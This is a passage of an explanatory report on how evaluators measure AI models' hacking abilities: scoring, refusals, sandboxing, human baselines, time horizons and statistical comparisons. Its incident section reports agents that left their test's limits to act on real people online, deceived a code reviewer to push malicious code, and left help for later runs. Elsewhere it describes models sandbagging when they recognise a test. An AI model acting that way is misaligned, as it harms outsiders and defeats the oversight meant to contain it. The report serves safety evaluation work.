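The draft contrasts these with attacks on a closely watched remote system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The chance of success on each attempt matters most here, and an 89% score for the best of ten attempts would greatly overstate the danger. High accuracy also matters when a person has to check every flaw the model reports.

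A single operation may include both situations. An attacker can spend weeks perfecting an exploit in private and then have one chance to use it. To assess that operation, evaluators would need the best-of-many score for the preparation and the single-try score for the final step. Attackers who don't need a particular victim can also get ten tries by attacking ten organisations once each. With a 20% chance per attack, they would expect two successes, even if every victim would have stopped a second attempt.

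The Zero Energy results give unusually strong evidence about the chance of success in a single run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on that range. An agent with a 78% chance of success per run would do this only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's chance per run is probably above 78%.

### Refusals and switched-off safeguards

A model that refuses a task gets the same zero as one that tried and failed. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes safety evaluations, which measure a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, from measurements of specific capabilities. Safety evaluations are meant to detect refusals, but in capability measurements refusals make the model look less capable than it is.

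Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, refuses 30, solves 35 and fails 35. It solved 35% of all attempts and 50% of those it didn't refuse. The 50% figure is a fair estimate of its score without refusals only if the refused tasks were about as hard as the others. They may not have been, since a model may be more likely to refuse the tasks that look most like serious attacks. These results are only enough to conclude that the agent would have scored between 35% and 65% if it had never refused.

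Evaluators can avoid the problem by testing a version of the model without safeguards. *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommended testing a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has not trained to refuse, and running it without filters. Developers can make such versions for their own tests. They may also let trusted outsiders switch off classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. AISI tested the models on Zero Energy this way.

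There are other good reasons to want the unprotected score. The NIST draft describes safeguards as often brittle, because a model trained to decline a harmful request will often comply if someone rephrases it. An attacker who stole the model could also remove its filters. Whichever score they use, evaluators comparing two models need to test both with the same setting. If they tested last year's model with its filters on and this year's with them off, part of any apparent progress would come from removing the filters.

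### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and test environments contain many clues. In April 2026, AISI described an agent that had identified the organisation testing it from inside an isolated environment.

A model that recognizes it is being tested could lower its capability score by holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. Better tools and larger budgets wouldn't reveal the missing ability, because the model wouldn't be trying to use it. This is one of the few ways a well-equipped test could greatly underestimate an ability.

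A model that detects it is being tested could also score higher. Test designers usually make sure that a task has a solution, so the model has a reason to keep searching after a real intruder would have given up. It might look for the flag where testers tend to put it, or attack the grading program instead of the target. It might also agree to do something in an exercise that it would refuse to do to a real victim, which would distort conclusions about its willingness but wouldn't change its ability.

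Evaluators can search the transcripts for remarks about being tested, although a model can notice a test without mentioning it. They can also run the same task with and without the obvious clues. A difference in results would show that the clues matter. No difference would be weaker evidence that recognising a test has no effect, because the model might recognise both versions as tests.

### Isolation and the incidents of 2026

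Evaluators run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach. Its purpose is similar to that of a browser's sandbox, but it contains the agent itself. AISI describes its tools for building sandboxes in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*.

Isolation makes a test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet to download tools, read manuals and look up recent flaws. An agent without internet access may fail at a task it could easily do online, so its score is a lower bound for an attacker with a connection. Giving the agent access raises the risk of contamination and lets it act on people and systems unrelated to the test.

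By early August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models broke out of their constraints during hacking tests, according to Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*. In OpenAI's case, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI then disclosed an incident of its own.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which seven models made 122 runs on two ranges in July. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project and used deception to pressure the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no evidence of real-world harm.

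Seventeen of the actions came from Claude Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, and two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five is a poor guide to how often it would do such things elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity and the runs were not independent. One agent had left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. This is a problem for scoring as well as for safety, because the formula for repeated tries assumes that no attempt helps the next, and agents with an open internet connection can leave help for later attempts.

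None of the agents had escaped from AISI's sandbox. The institute had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's, and it had disabled the developers' classifiers. Its staff had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and, by the institute's own account, did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. They had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody had set up real-time monitoring.

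An error in the test's instructions also contributed, leading the agent in a number of runs to wrongly conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. The error doesn't explain every case, because in some runs agents went beyond the limits even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Checking beforehand that a task is solvable as written helps prevent such behavior and also makes a score of zero meaningful.

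AISI couldn't tell when the agents had treated their targets as real and when they had treated them as part of a fictional exercise, and its early analysis found signs of both. If the agents thought the targets were fictional, realistic tests may carry a danger that ordinary use does not, but if they knew the people were real, the behaviour is more worrying for anyone who gives such a model a hard task and internet access.

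AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it could resume most of its testing, having made the three changes it had promised:

- It tightened its controls on internet access. Under the plan in the incident report, testers have to justify giving an agent access, where it had previously been the default on ranges.
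- It introduced monitoring while an evaluation runs, which is meant to flag or block actions outside the task.
- It reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. The plan included extra checks that tasks are correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

The institute called this the first phase of the work. Later that month, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) stated the underlying principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, likewise warns testers against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises them to give agents few permissions, use credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

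This advice matters most for capability tests, because measuring capability often requires switching the safeguards off. It is still worth instructing the model to stay within the test, but the model may ignore the instruction, and then only the environment can keep it from reaching systems outside the test.

Testers can tighten isolation without losing much realism if they install the usual tools in advance, keep local copies of manuals and software packages, and open connections only to the few outside sites that a task requires. Some realism will still be lost, for example when an attack depends on an obscure tool that nobody thought to include, but testers should be able to see in the transcripts that the agent looked for it.

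Changing the controls also means that new results can't be compared directly with older ones. If a model tested in June could use the whole internet and one tested in November could reach only approved sites, the newer model might score lower even if it is no less capable. To compare them fairly, evaluators have to retest the older model under the new controls.

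## Comparing models with human experts

When evaluators compare a model with people, the people they choose and how they measure human performance can change the result as much as the model's tools or token budget can.

### How evaluators obtain a human baseline

The most direct method is to hire experts and time them on the same tasks as the model. AISI has done this for over a third of the short, self-contained tasks in its hacking suite. Long tasks are the hardest to time because one attempt can take an expert more than a working day. AISI has only a few timings for its six longest tasks, and it notes that other experts might have been faster or slower.

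A task can look quicker than it is if evaluators average only the times of the experts who finish. Suppose five experts attempt a task with a limit of eight hours. One finishes in three hours, another in five, and the other three run out of time. The average of the successful times is four hours, so a model that solved the task would be credited with four hours of expert work, even though a typical expert would need more than eight.

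Asking experts how long a task would take is cheaper than timing them, and AISI does this for the rest of its suite, but the estimates may be too high or too low. For example, an estimator who already knows the solution may not allow enough time for dead ends. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) was an early attempt to apply this kind of measurement to hacking. Peters, a software engineer and not a security specialist, estimated most of the human times with help from a language model. He relied on the model more heavily as the tasks got longer, so his estimates were weakest for some of the tasks that matter most in judging the best models.

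Hacking competitions provide measured human solve times for free. Cybench, a benchmark of 40 challenges from CTF competitions around the world, records how long the first team took to solve each one. These times range from 2 minutes to 25 hours. They are usually much shorter than an ordinary professional would need, because each is the best result in a field that includes some of the world's strongest teams, whose members can divide up the work. But a recorded time can also be too long, because it includes any hours the team spent on other challenges before starting that one.

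A task's estimated length can depend heavily on which human solving time evaluators use. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives solving times for Empties, a cryptography problem in which contestants recover a secret key from 19 signed messages. The fastest team took 25 minutes, while the median among the teams that solved it was 5 hours and 52 minutes. Evaluators could therefore call Empties a 25-minute task or a six-hour task. The second figure is 14 times the first, or nearly four doublings, which would take models about a year and a half at the pace AISI estimated in February 2026.

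Evaluators can also give people and models the same targets and score both, which avoids converting difficulty into time. The result then depends on who takes part. RAND gave a set of CTF challenges to novices and to more technical users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The participants had chatbots from August 2025 and up to eight hours, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. In 2026, RAND tried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. An agent can now do what a non-specialist with a chatbot could not do a year earlier, but this doesn't show how agents compare with experts. The recorded times may also be slightly too short, because one model used progress that another model had already made on a target.

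AISI also sorts tasks by the experience they require. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the levels as technical non-expert, apprentice (one to three years in cybersecurity), practitioner (three to ten) and expert (over ten). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that by late 2025, models completed apprentice tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and one had completed an expert task for the first time. The experience a task requires is different from the time it takes, since an expert may need only 20 minutes for a task that a beginner would never finish.

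### How a time horizon works

A time horizon combines the human baselines and a model's results into one figure. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software tasks, and Peters and AISI adopted it for hacking.

Evaluators give each task a human time, run the model on all the tasks and record its passes and failures. They then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The curve is logistic, which means that it has an S shape. It starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

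P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *H* is the 50% horizon, the value of *t* at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope, *b*, determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the values of *H* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Because the formula uses logarithms, every doubling of *t* is an equal step in difficulty, whether from ten minutes to twenty or from ten hours to twenty.

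Suppose the fit gives a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.69 per doubling. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the slope multiplied by the number of doublings between the task and the 50% horizon must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39:

1.39 / 0.69 ≈ 2 doublings

With this slope, each halving of the task's length doubles the odds of success, so the 80% horizon is 120 minutes halved twice, or 30 minutes.

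| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Two models with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability. In the example, the 80% horizon would be 60 minutes with a slope of 1.39 but about seven and a half minutes with a slope of 0.35.

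A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds, on average, 50% of the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, so it can't necessarily do everything an expert can do in that time. The model itself may take a few minutes or all day to finish one of these tasks.

AISI probably fits the same curve as METR, whose method it credited for the 50% horizons it published in December 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* also defines the horizon as METR does, as the difficulty, in human time, at which a model's success rate drops below 50%. AISI didn't name the curve it fitted when it published 80% horizons in May 2026. The exponential curve it mentioned describes how horizons grow from one generation of models to the next.

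The 80% horizon is often estimated from more data than the 50% horizon, because most test suites contain more short tasks than long ones. For example, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to 50 mathematics problems, only three or four of which took people longer than any model's 50% horizon. The 90% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 1.77 to 9.25 hours. Many more problems were close to the models' 80% horizons, which were between 1 and 1.35 hours.

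### How fast horizons are growing

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in AISI's suite, attempted under its usual token cap. If Sonnet 4.5's curve had the same slope as the one in the example above, its 50% horizon would be about an hour.

To measure the pace of progress, AISI takes the models that were the most capable when they came out and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. (These are models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering.) Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. The two rates imply very different growth over a year:

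2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

Some of the difference between the estimates may not be real acceleration. In its December report, AISI called eight months an upper bound. That report showed models from before reasoning models existed, while the February estimate starts in late 2024. It also used expert estimates for the human times, but by May AISI was using timed baselines for part of the suite.

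Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. The suite could no longer measure them properly. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the token cap. When a model hardly ever fails, the fitting procedure has almost no data for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 80% or 50%. Perfect results on tasks of up to 12 hours are therefore consistent with a horizon of two days or of two months.

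AISI also checked whether its trend depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, and the pre-Mythos doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That is reassuring about the choice of models, but it doesn't test the choice of tasks, because every model's horizon comes from the same suite. A different set of long tasks could raise or lower the horizons of all the strongest models together.

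AISI doesn't seem to have published a newer doubling time as of December 2026. In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that raising the compute limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve, so a doubling time holds only for the limit used to measure it. AISI's newest cyber result, in its December report on Zero Energy, comes from a cyber range, not from the task suite used to estimate time horizons.

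Other researchers have found a similar pace. In July 2025, Peters estimated that horizons were doubling about every five months. His work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, as he wrote in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Lyptus's larger study, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated from METR's results that horizons for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

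The horizon estimates agree much less than the doubling times do. For the best models of mid-2025, Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes, while AISI reported over an hour. Several features of Peters's study pushed his figure down. For Cybench, he measured task length by the first-solve times of elite teams, and he used such times as a reference when estimating the length of other challenges. He gave each model a single attempt with no more than 25 tool calls. He also found that some of the existing benchmark tasks were impossible to solve as supplied.

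Lyptus estimated horizons of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The Decoder reported that raising the token budget from two million to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon to 10.5 hours. Most of the apparent growth from Peters's six minutes to Lyptus's three hours, which would mean horizons doubled about every two months, comes from the change in method.

Doubling times agree better because an error by a constant factor cancels out. If every human time in a study is half what it should be, every horizon is also halved, and the doubling time stays the same. The error doesn't cancel if the factor grows with the length of the task. Suppose the true horizon rises from 15 minutes to four hours over 20 months, which is four doublings, or one every five months. If the baselines are right for 15-minute tasks but put four-hour tasks at only one hour, the evaluators will measure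 two doublings, or one every ten months. First-solve times may cause this error, since elite teams probably have a bigger advantage over ordinary professionals on hard challenges than on easy ones.

CTF challenges will also soon be inadequate for measuring the longest horizons. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) listed as one of its weaknesses that all its long tasks came from competitions. By then, Claude Opus 4.5 was solving about 82% of a subset of Cybench on the first attempt.

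### GPT-5 in hacking competitions

In 2025, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research entered GPT-5 in three live CTF competitions. They pasted the challenges into ChatGPT or gave them to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a solution from ChatGPT failed, they showed it the error message and it fixed the mistake on the first try. The organisers had written new challenges for the events, so GPT-5 could not have memorised the answers.

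GPT-5 got its best result in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the year's hardest events. It came 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge, ahead of 93% of them. It came 49th of 474 in corCTF and 43rd of 518 in snakeCTF, a less important event that the researchers used as a test run.

Reworr and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 outperformed 93% of human experts, but the ranking compares it with teams. A team could be a dozen specialists or one student competing for the first time, and it needed to solve only one challenge to be ranked. Against individual professionals, GPT-5 might have ranked higher because they would not have pooled their work, or lower because fewer of them would have been casual entrants. GPT-5 solved only ten challenges in total across the three events but placed in roughly the top tenth each time, which suggests that most teams solved very few.

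GPT-5 finished 25th in the ASIS event, between teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. This comparison makes the result sound more impressive than it probably is. The third-best team in the world would not normally finish 24th, and it may have entered with only some of its members or played below its usual standard, so a single event is weak evidence of any contestant's strength.

GPT-5 was in the top three for about a third of the ASIS event, then dropped back. It seems to have solved the challenges it could quickly and then stalled, while people kept working on the others. It solved the Empties challenge in 35 minutes, ten minutes slower than the fastest team but in a tenth of the median team's time. The comparison with the median overstates its advantage, because the researchers counted human times from when the organisers published the challenge, including any hours a team spent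 asleep or on something else.

### Agents and penetration testers on a live network

Organisations pay penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. Unlike CTF contestants, who know that every challenge has a solution, penetration testers have to find out which of thousands of machines are worth attacking. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared ten professionals with AI agents on the computer science network of a large university. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, and people were using it at the time.

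The researchers paid each professional a flat $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work, spread over up to four days. The professionals and the agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine, and the professionals also had an account with a student's permissions. Most of the agents used existing scaffolds, but the researchers built a new one, ARTEMIS. Its supervising model divides the work among subagents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. A member of the team watched every run and could stop it.

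The scoring rewards technical skill as well as the danger of the flaw. Each valid finding earns points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one, plus a complexity score based on how hard the flaw was to detect (*D*) and to exploit (*E*). The complexity score is *D* + *E* if the tester exploited the flaw and *D* − 0.2*E* if the tester only confirmed that it existed. A critical flaw with *D* = 4 and *E* = 5 is therefore worth 17 points to someone who exploits it and 11 to someone who only confirms it.

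| Tester | Rank | Valid findings | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 of 13 | 111.4 | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | $59 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 8 of 8 | 90.0 | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | Not given |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | Not given |

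The best version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It would also have come second if scored on severity alone, and third if scored on complexity alone or on the number of valid findings. But each version ran only once, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The top professional had also studied the network from outside before the timed test began.

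The study's best-known cost figure, $18 an hour against $60 for a professional, is for the version of ARTEMIS that came seventh. The version that came second cost about as much as a person. The cheaper version still did well for its price, producing six valid findings in ten hours for about $180. A professional at $60 an hour produced seven on average in the same time, for about $600.

The $60 figure comes from the average salary of an American penetration tester. The participants received $200 an hour if they worked the ten hours requested, and using that rate would make the agents look even cheaper. However, the agents' costs leave out the people who watched them and the time that staff spent on invalid reports. Invalid reports made up almost half of the cheap version's submissions, whereas eight of the ten professionals submitted none.

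GPT-5's results depended heavily on the scaffold. It scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS but came last with 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler scaffold. On Cybench, the two combinations scored 48.6% and 45.9%, a difference of about one task. A scaffold that keeps track of many leads over many hours helps little on a self-contained challenge. An evaluator who had compared people only with GPT-5 in CyAgent would have concluded that the model was worse than every professional, and could not have discovered the mistake from the Cybench scores.

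Lin and colleagues report that they designed a second version of the ARTEMIS scaffold after comparing its approach with that of a strong human participant. If either of the ranked versions includes those changes, its result is partly due to tuning on the test itself.

The test was also shorter than most penetration tests, which last one or two weeks. More time would probably have helped the professionals, since the best of them tended to build on a foothold while ARTEMIS reported a flaw and moved on. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. This made the test easier for both ARTEMIS and the professionals, but it also means the study can't show which would have been better at avoiding detection.

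### Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for models

Time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models, but this is not true of many individual tasks. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

In the university study, eight of the ten professionals found that they could control Windows machines through a web page that didn't ask for a password. The researchers rated this flaw among the easiest to find and exploit. The AI agent ARTEMIS missed it because it couldn't work properly with graphical interfaces. It reported some minor flaws in the same product and moved on.

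Both versions of ARTEMIS, however, broke into an older device for managing servers remotely, which none of the professionals managed to do. Six of the professionals broke into a newer model with the same weakness, but the older one's encryption was so outdated that their browsers would not open its login page. Both versions of ARTEMIS worked from the command line, where they could bypass this restriction.

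People can also easily recognise a failed login by looking at the screen. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login because the server had returned a code meaning "OK", when the server had only sent the agent back to the login page.

Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With enough help, it found all four. They concluded that its main difficulty was recognising patterns that pointed to a flaw, and that it had the technical skill to exploit the flaws it recognised. The total time a human takes on a task doesn't separate recognising a flaw from exploiting it. For example, a model might need only five minutes to write an exploit that takes an expert two hours, but never notice the odd behaviour that the expert spotted in ten minutes.

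This limits what evaluators can conclude from a horizon. Text-based, self-contained tasks suit current models, so a horizon measured on them may be much too high for attacks that involve graphical interfaces or a large, noisy network. Peters found that human time predicted success reasonably well within his set of tasks. His curves had pseudo-R² values (a measure of fit) between 0.25 and 0.40, which is good by the usual standard but leaves a lot of variation unexplained.

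AISI defends human baselines as a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives, which do have serious problems. One alternative is to rate tasks as easy or hard in advance, but Irregular's ratings for FrontierCyber were a poor guide to which challenges models would solve. Another is to infer difficulty from the models' results, so that a task is hard if few models solve it. This ranks tasks well for the models already tested, but it can't show independently that a new model has become more capable in human terms. *BRIDGE* (2026) addresses this by fitting a straight line relating the difficulty inferred from models to the logarithm of human time, then using the line to predict human times for untimed tasks. It still needs a set of timed tasks to fix the scale.

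There is also some direct evidence that human time tracks how difficult tasks are for models. In AISI's tests across seven benchmarks, models needed more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. So human time can be a good guide to the average difficulty of a large group of tasks, even if it's a poor guide to the difficulty of any one task. Horizons depend only on it being a good guide to the average, as long as the suite is large and varied.

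According to METR (2026), human baselines also help evaluators generalise to entirely new tasks. If a company learns that a certain kind of intrusion takes a professional half an hour, it can look up a model's chance of success on half-hour tasks without running the model, which it could not do from a fixed benchmark score alone.

METR adds that many of these baselines will stop being useful as models become very good. This is already happening in hacking. To measure a model that reliably solves 12-hour tasks, evaluators would need tasks that take experts days or weeks, and several experts to attempt each one. Evaluators couldn't have timed experts in advance on the zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found in current products, because no expert was known to have found those flaws.

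## Comparing models with one another

Comparisons between models are much easier to repeat than comparisons with human experts, because an older model is usually available and can attempt a task as often as the evaluators like.

### Relative capability assessments

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes relative capability assessments, in which a developer compares a new model with a reference model whose risk it already understands. The developer runs both models on the same tasks under similar conditions and infers the new model's risk from the difference in results.

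Suppose a developer has thoroughly tested model A and judged it safe to sell without special safeguards. The developer then builds model B, which is smaller and cheaper, and gives both models the same 200 hacking tasks. If B does clearly worse, the developer can conclude that B is also safe to sell without special safeguards and skip the more expensive tests. The Forum also accepts comparisons when A is safe only because of certain safeguards. In that case, B is acceptable if it performs about as well as A and will have similar safeguards.

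When the new model does better than every reference model, the next step depends on how close it may be to a capability threshold. A modest gain needn't trigger more testing if the model is so far below the threshold that even a large measurement error wouldn't put it close, but near the threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could reflect a large gain in dangerous ability. Many developers therefore decide in advance how large a gain, or how much time since the last full assessment, will trigger more thorough testing.

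The Forum recommends comparing models under like conditions, which means prompting them in the same way, checking that neither was trained on the answers, finding out whether low scores come from refusals or deliberate underperformance, and testing both at a similar stage of development. It also recommends several runs with varied prompts.

The method works best for models behind the frontier, because the most capable model in the world has no stronger, better-understood model to be compared with. A new model may also have an ability that the reference model lacked, such as operating a graphical interface, and could then pose a new risk despite a lower benchmark score. The Forum leaves such cases to subject experts. If the developer was wrong about the reference model, it will also be wrong about the new one for the same reason.

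### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, AISI compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview on its suite of short tasks, which then had 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the average success rates at the expert level:

| Model | Expert tasks | Equivalent successes in 105 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 |
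| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 |

The last column is an inference. If every model made the same number of attempts, 105 is the smallest number that fits all four percentages, for example five attempts at each of 21 tasks. With 105 attempts each, GPT-5.5 would have three more successes than Mythos Preview.

The Decoder reports that this lead is within the margin of error. The size of the margin depends on how much information the repeated attempts add. If all 105 attempts were independent, GPT-5.5's score would have a margin of about 9 percentage points either way. If the model instead always solves some tasks and never solves the others, five attempts at a task give no more information than one, and the margin would be about 19 points when the score is used to estimate how GPT-5.5 would do on other expert tasks. The real margin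 is probably between the two. GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is clear with the smaller margin but doubtful with the larger one.

Mythos Preview's score also changed by more than the gap between the two leaders. In April, AISI reported a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Some of the tasks or settings may have changed before the later comparison, or the difference may be due to chance.

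GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview ranked in the opposite order on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview later completed it in 6 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI places the earlier checkpoint close to GPT-5.5 and the newer one well ahead, so evaluators need to report the exact version and test date with any score.

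### What ten runs can show

The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, but luck could easily produce this difference. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a gap at least this large would occur if the models were equally good. In that case, the nine successes could have fallen on any of the 20 runs, and one model or the other would lead by at least three in about 37% of the possible arrangements. This share is the p-value, and researchers usually want it below 5% before they call a difference statistically significant.

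Ten runs of each model are too few to tell whether the models are equal, so a p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that they are. If one model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, the other would need 9 successes for a p-value below 5%, since 8 gives about 7%. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, evaluators would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each model for an 80% chance of a significant result. AISI put the cost of a full run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 45 runs would cost about $4,000. That is cheap for a result that may influence who gets access to a model, although staff time and the computers that host the range cost extra.

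A confidence interval describes the uncertainty in a single score. It is a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. With ten independent runs, the intervals are very wide:

| Successes in 10 runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
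| 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

These intervals leave a 2.5% chance of error at each end. An evaluator who wants only an upper limit can put the whole 5% at that end, which gives a limit of about 26% for a model that failed every time:

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

A model that fails to complete an attack in all ten runs could still have a true success rate of about one in four. If each model had only ten tries at a range, the statement that no model has solved it is less reassuring than it sounds.

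All these intervals apply to one network. Fifty more runs on The Last Ones would help evaluators estimate a model's chance of completing it, but would hardly help them estimate the model's chance on a different network. For a general comparison, evaluators gain more from adding networks than from repeating the same one. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results, partly because it has so few ranges.

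### Why both models should get the same tasks

If two models attempt different tasks, one may score higher because its tasks were easier. Giving both the same tasks removes this source of error and lets evaluators compare the results question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this instead of comparing the models' overall averages.

CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult CTF challenges, for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, or about 201 and 187 challenges. Taken as two separate averages, these scores are too close to separate the models. But the same totals could come from very different patterns of success, as in these two invented cases:

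| Result | Mostly the same tasks | Often different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 177 | 147 |
| Only GPT-5.5 solved it | 24 | 54 |
| Only Mythos Preview solved it | 10 | 40 |
| Neither solved it | 74 | 44 |
| p-value of the difference | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails provide evidence about which is better. If there are 34 such tasks and GPT-5.5 solves 24 of them, that result would be unlikely if the two models were equally good. If there are 94 and GPT-5.5 solves 54, the difference could easily be luck. GPT-5.5 leads by 14 tasks in both cases, so readers can't tell from the models' total scores which case is closer to the truth. Evaluators can make their comparisons much more useful by publishing results for each task.

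*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that this paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A standard error measures how far a score would typically vary by chance, and the 95% margin is about twice as large. Counting related results as independent is one way to make the standard error too small.

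On ExploitBench, a benchmark that divides V8 exploitation into 16 steps, CAISI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 40.7% with a standard error of 1.1 points. An evaluator would get almost exactly that error by testing the model on all 41 flaws three times and treating the 1,968 step results as independent. But results for the same flaw are correlated, because an agent that never triggers the flaw also fails nearly all the steps after it. If CAISI did calculate the errors this way, they are too small for predicting how a model would do on other flaws. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, and its lead would probably still be clear with larger errors, but the 2.6-point difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 might not be.

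Comparing many models raises the chance of a false finding. Nine models form 36 pairs, and even if all nine were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% significance level would on average flag about two pairs as different. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a general knowledge test, correcting for the number of comparisons, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

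### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and change it. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they have trailed the best closed models in hacking. Defenders can use this gap to estimate how long they have before today's best hacking abilities are available to everybody.

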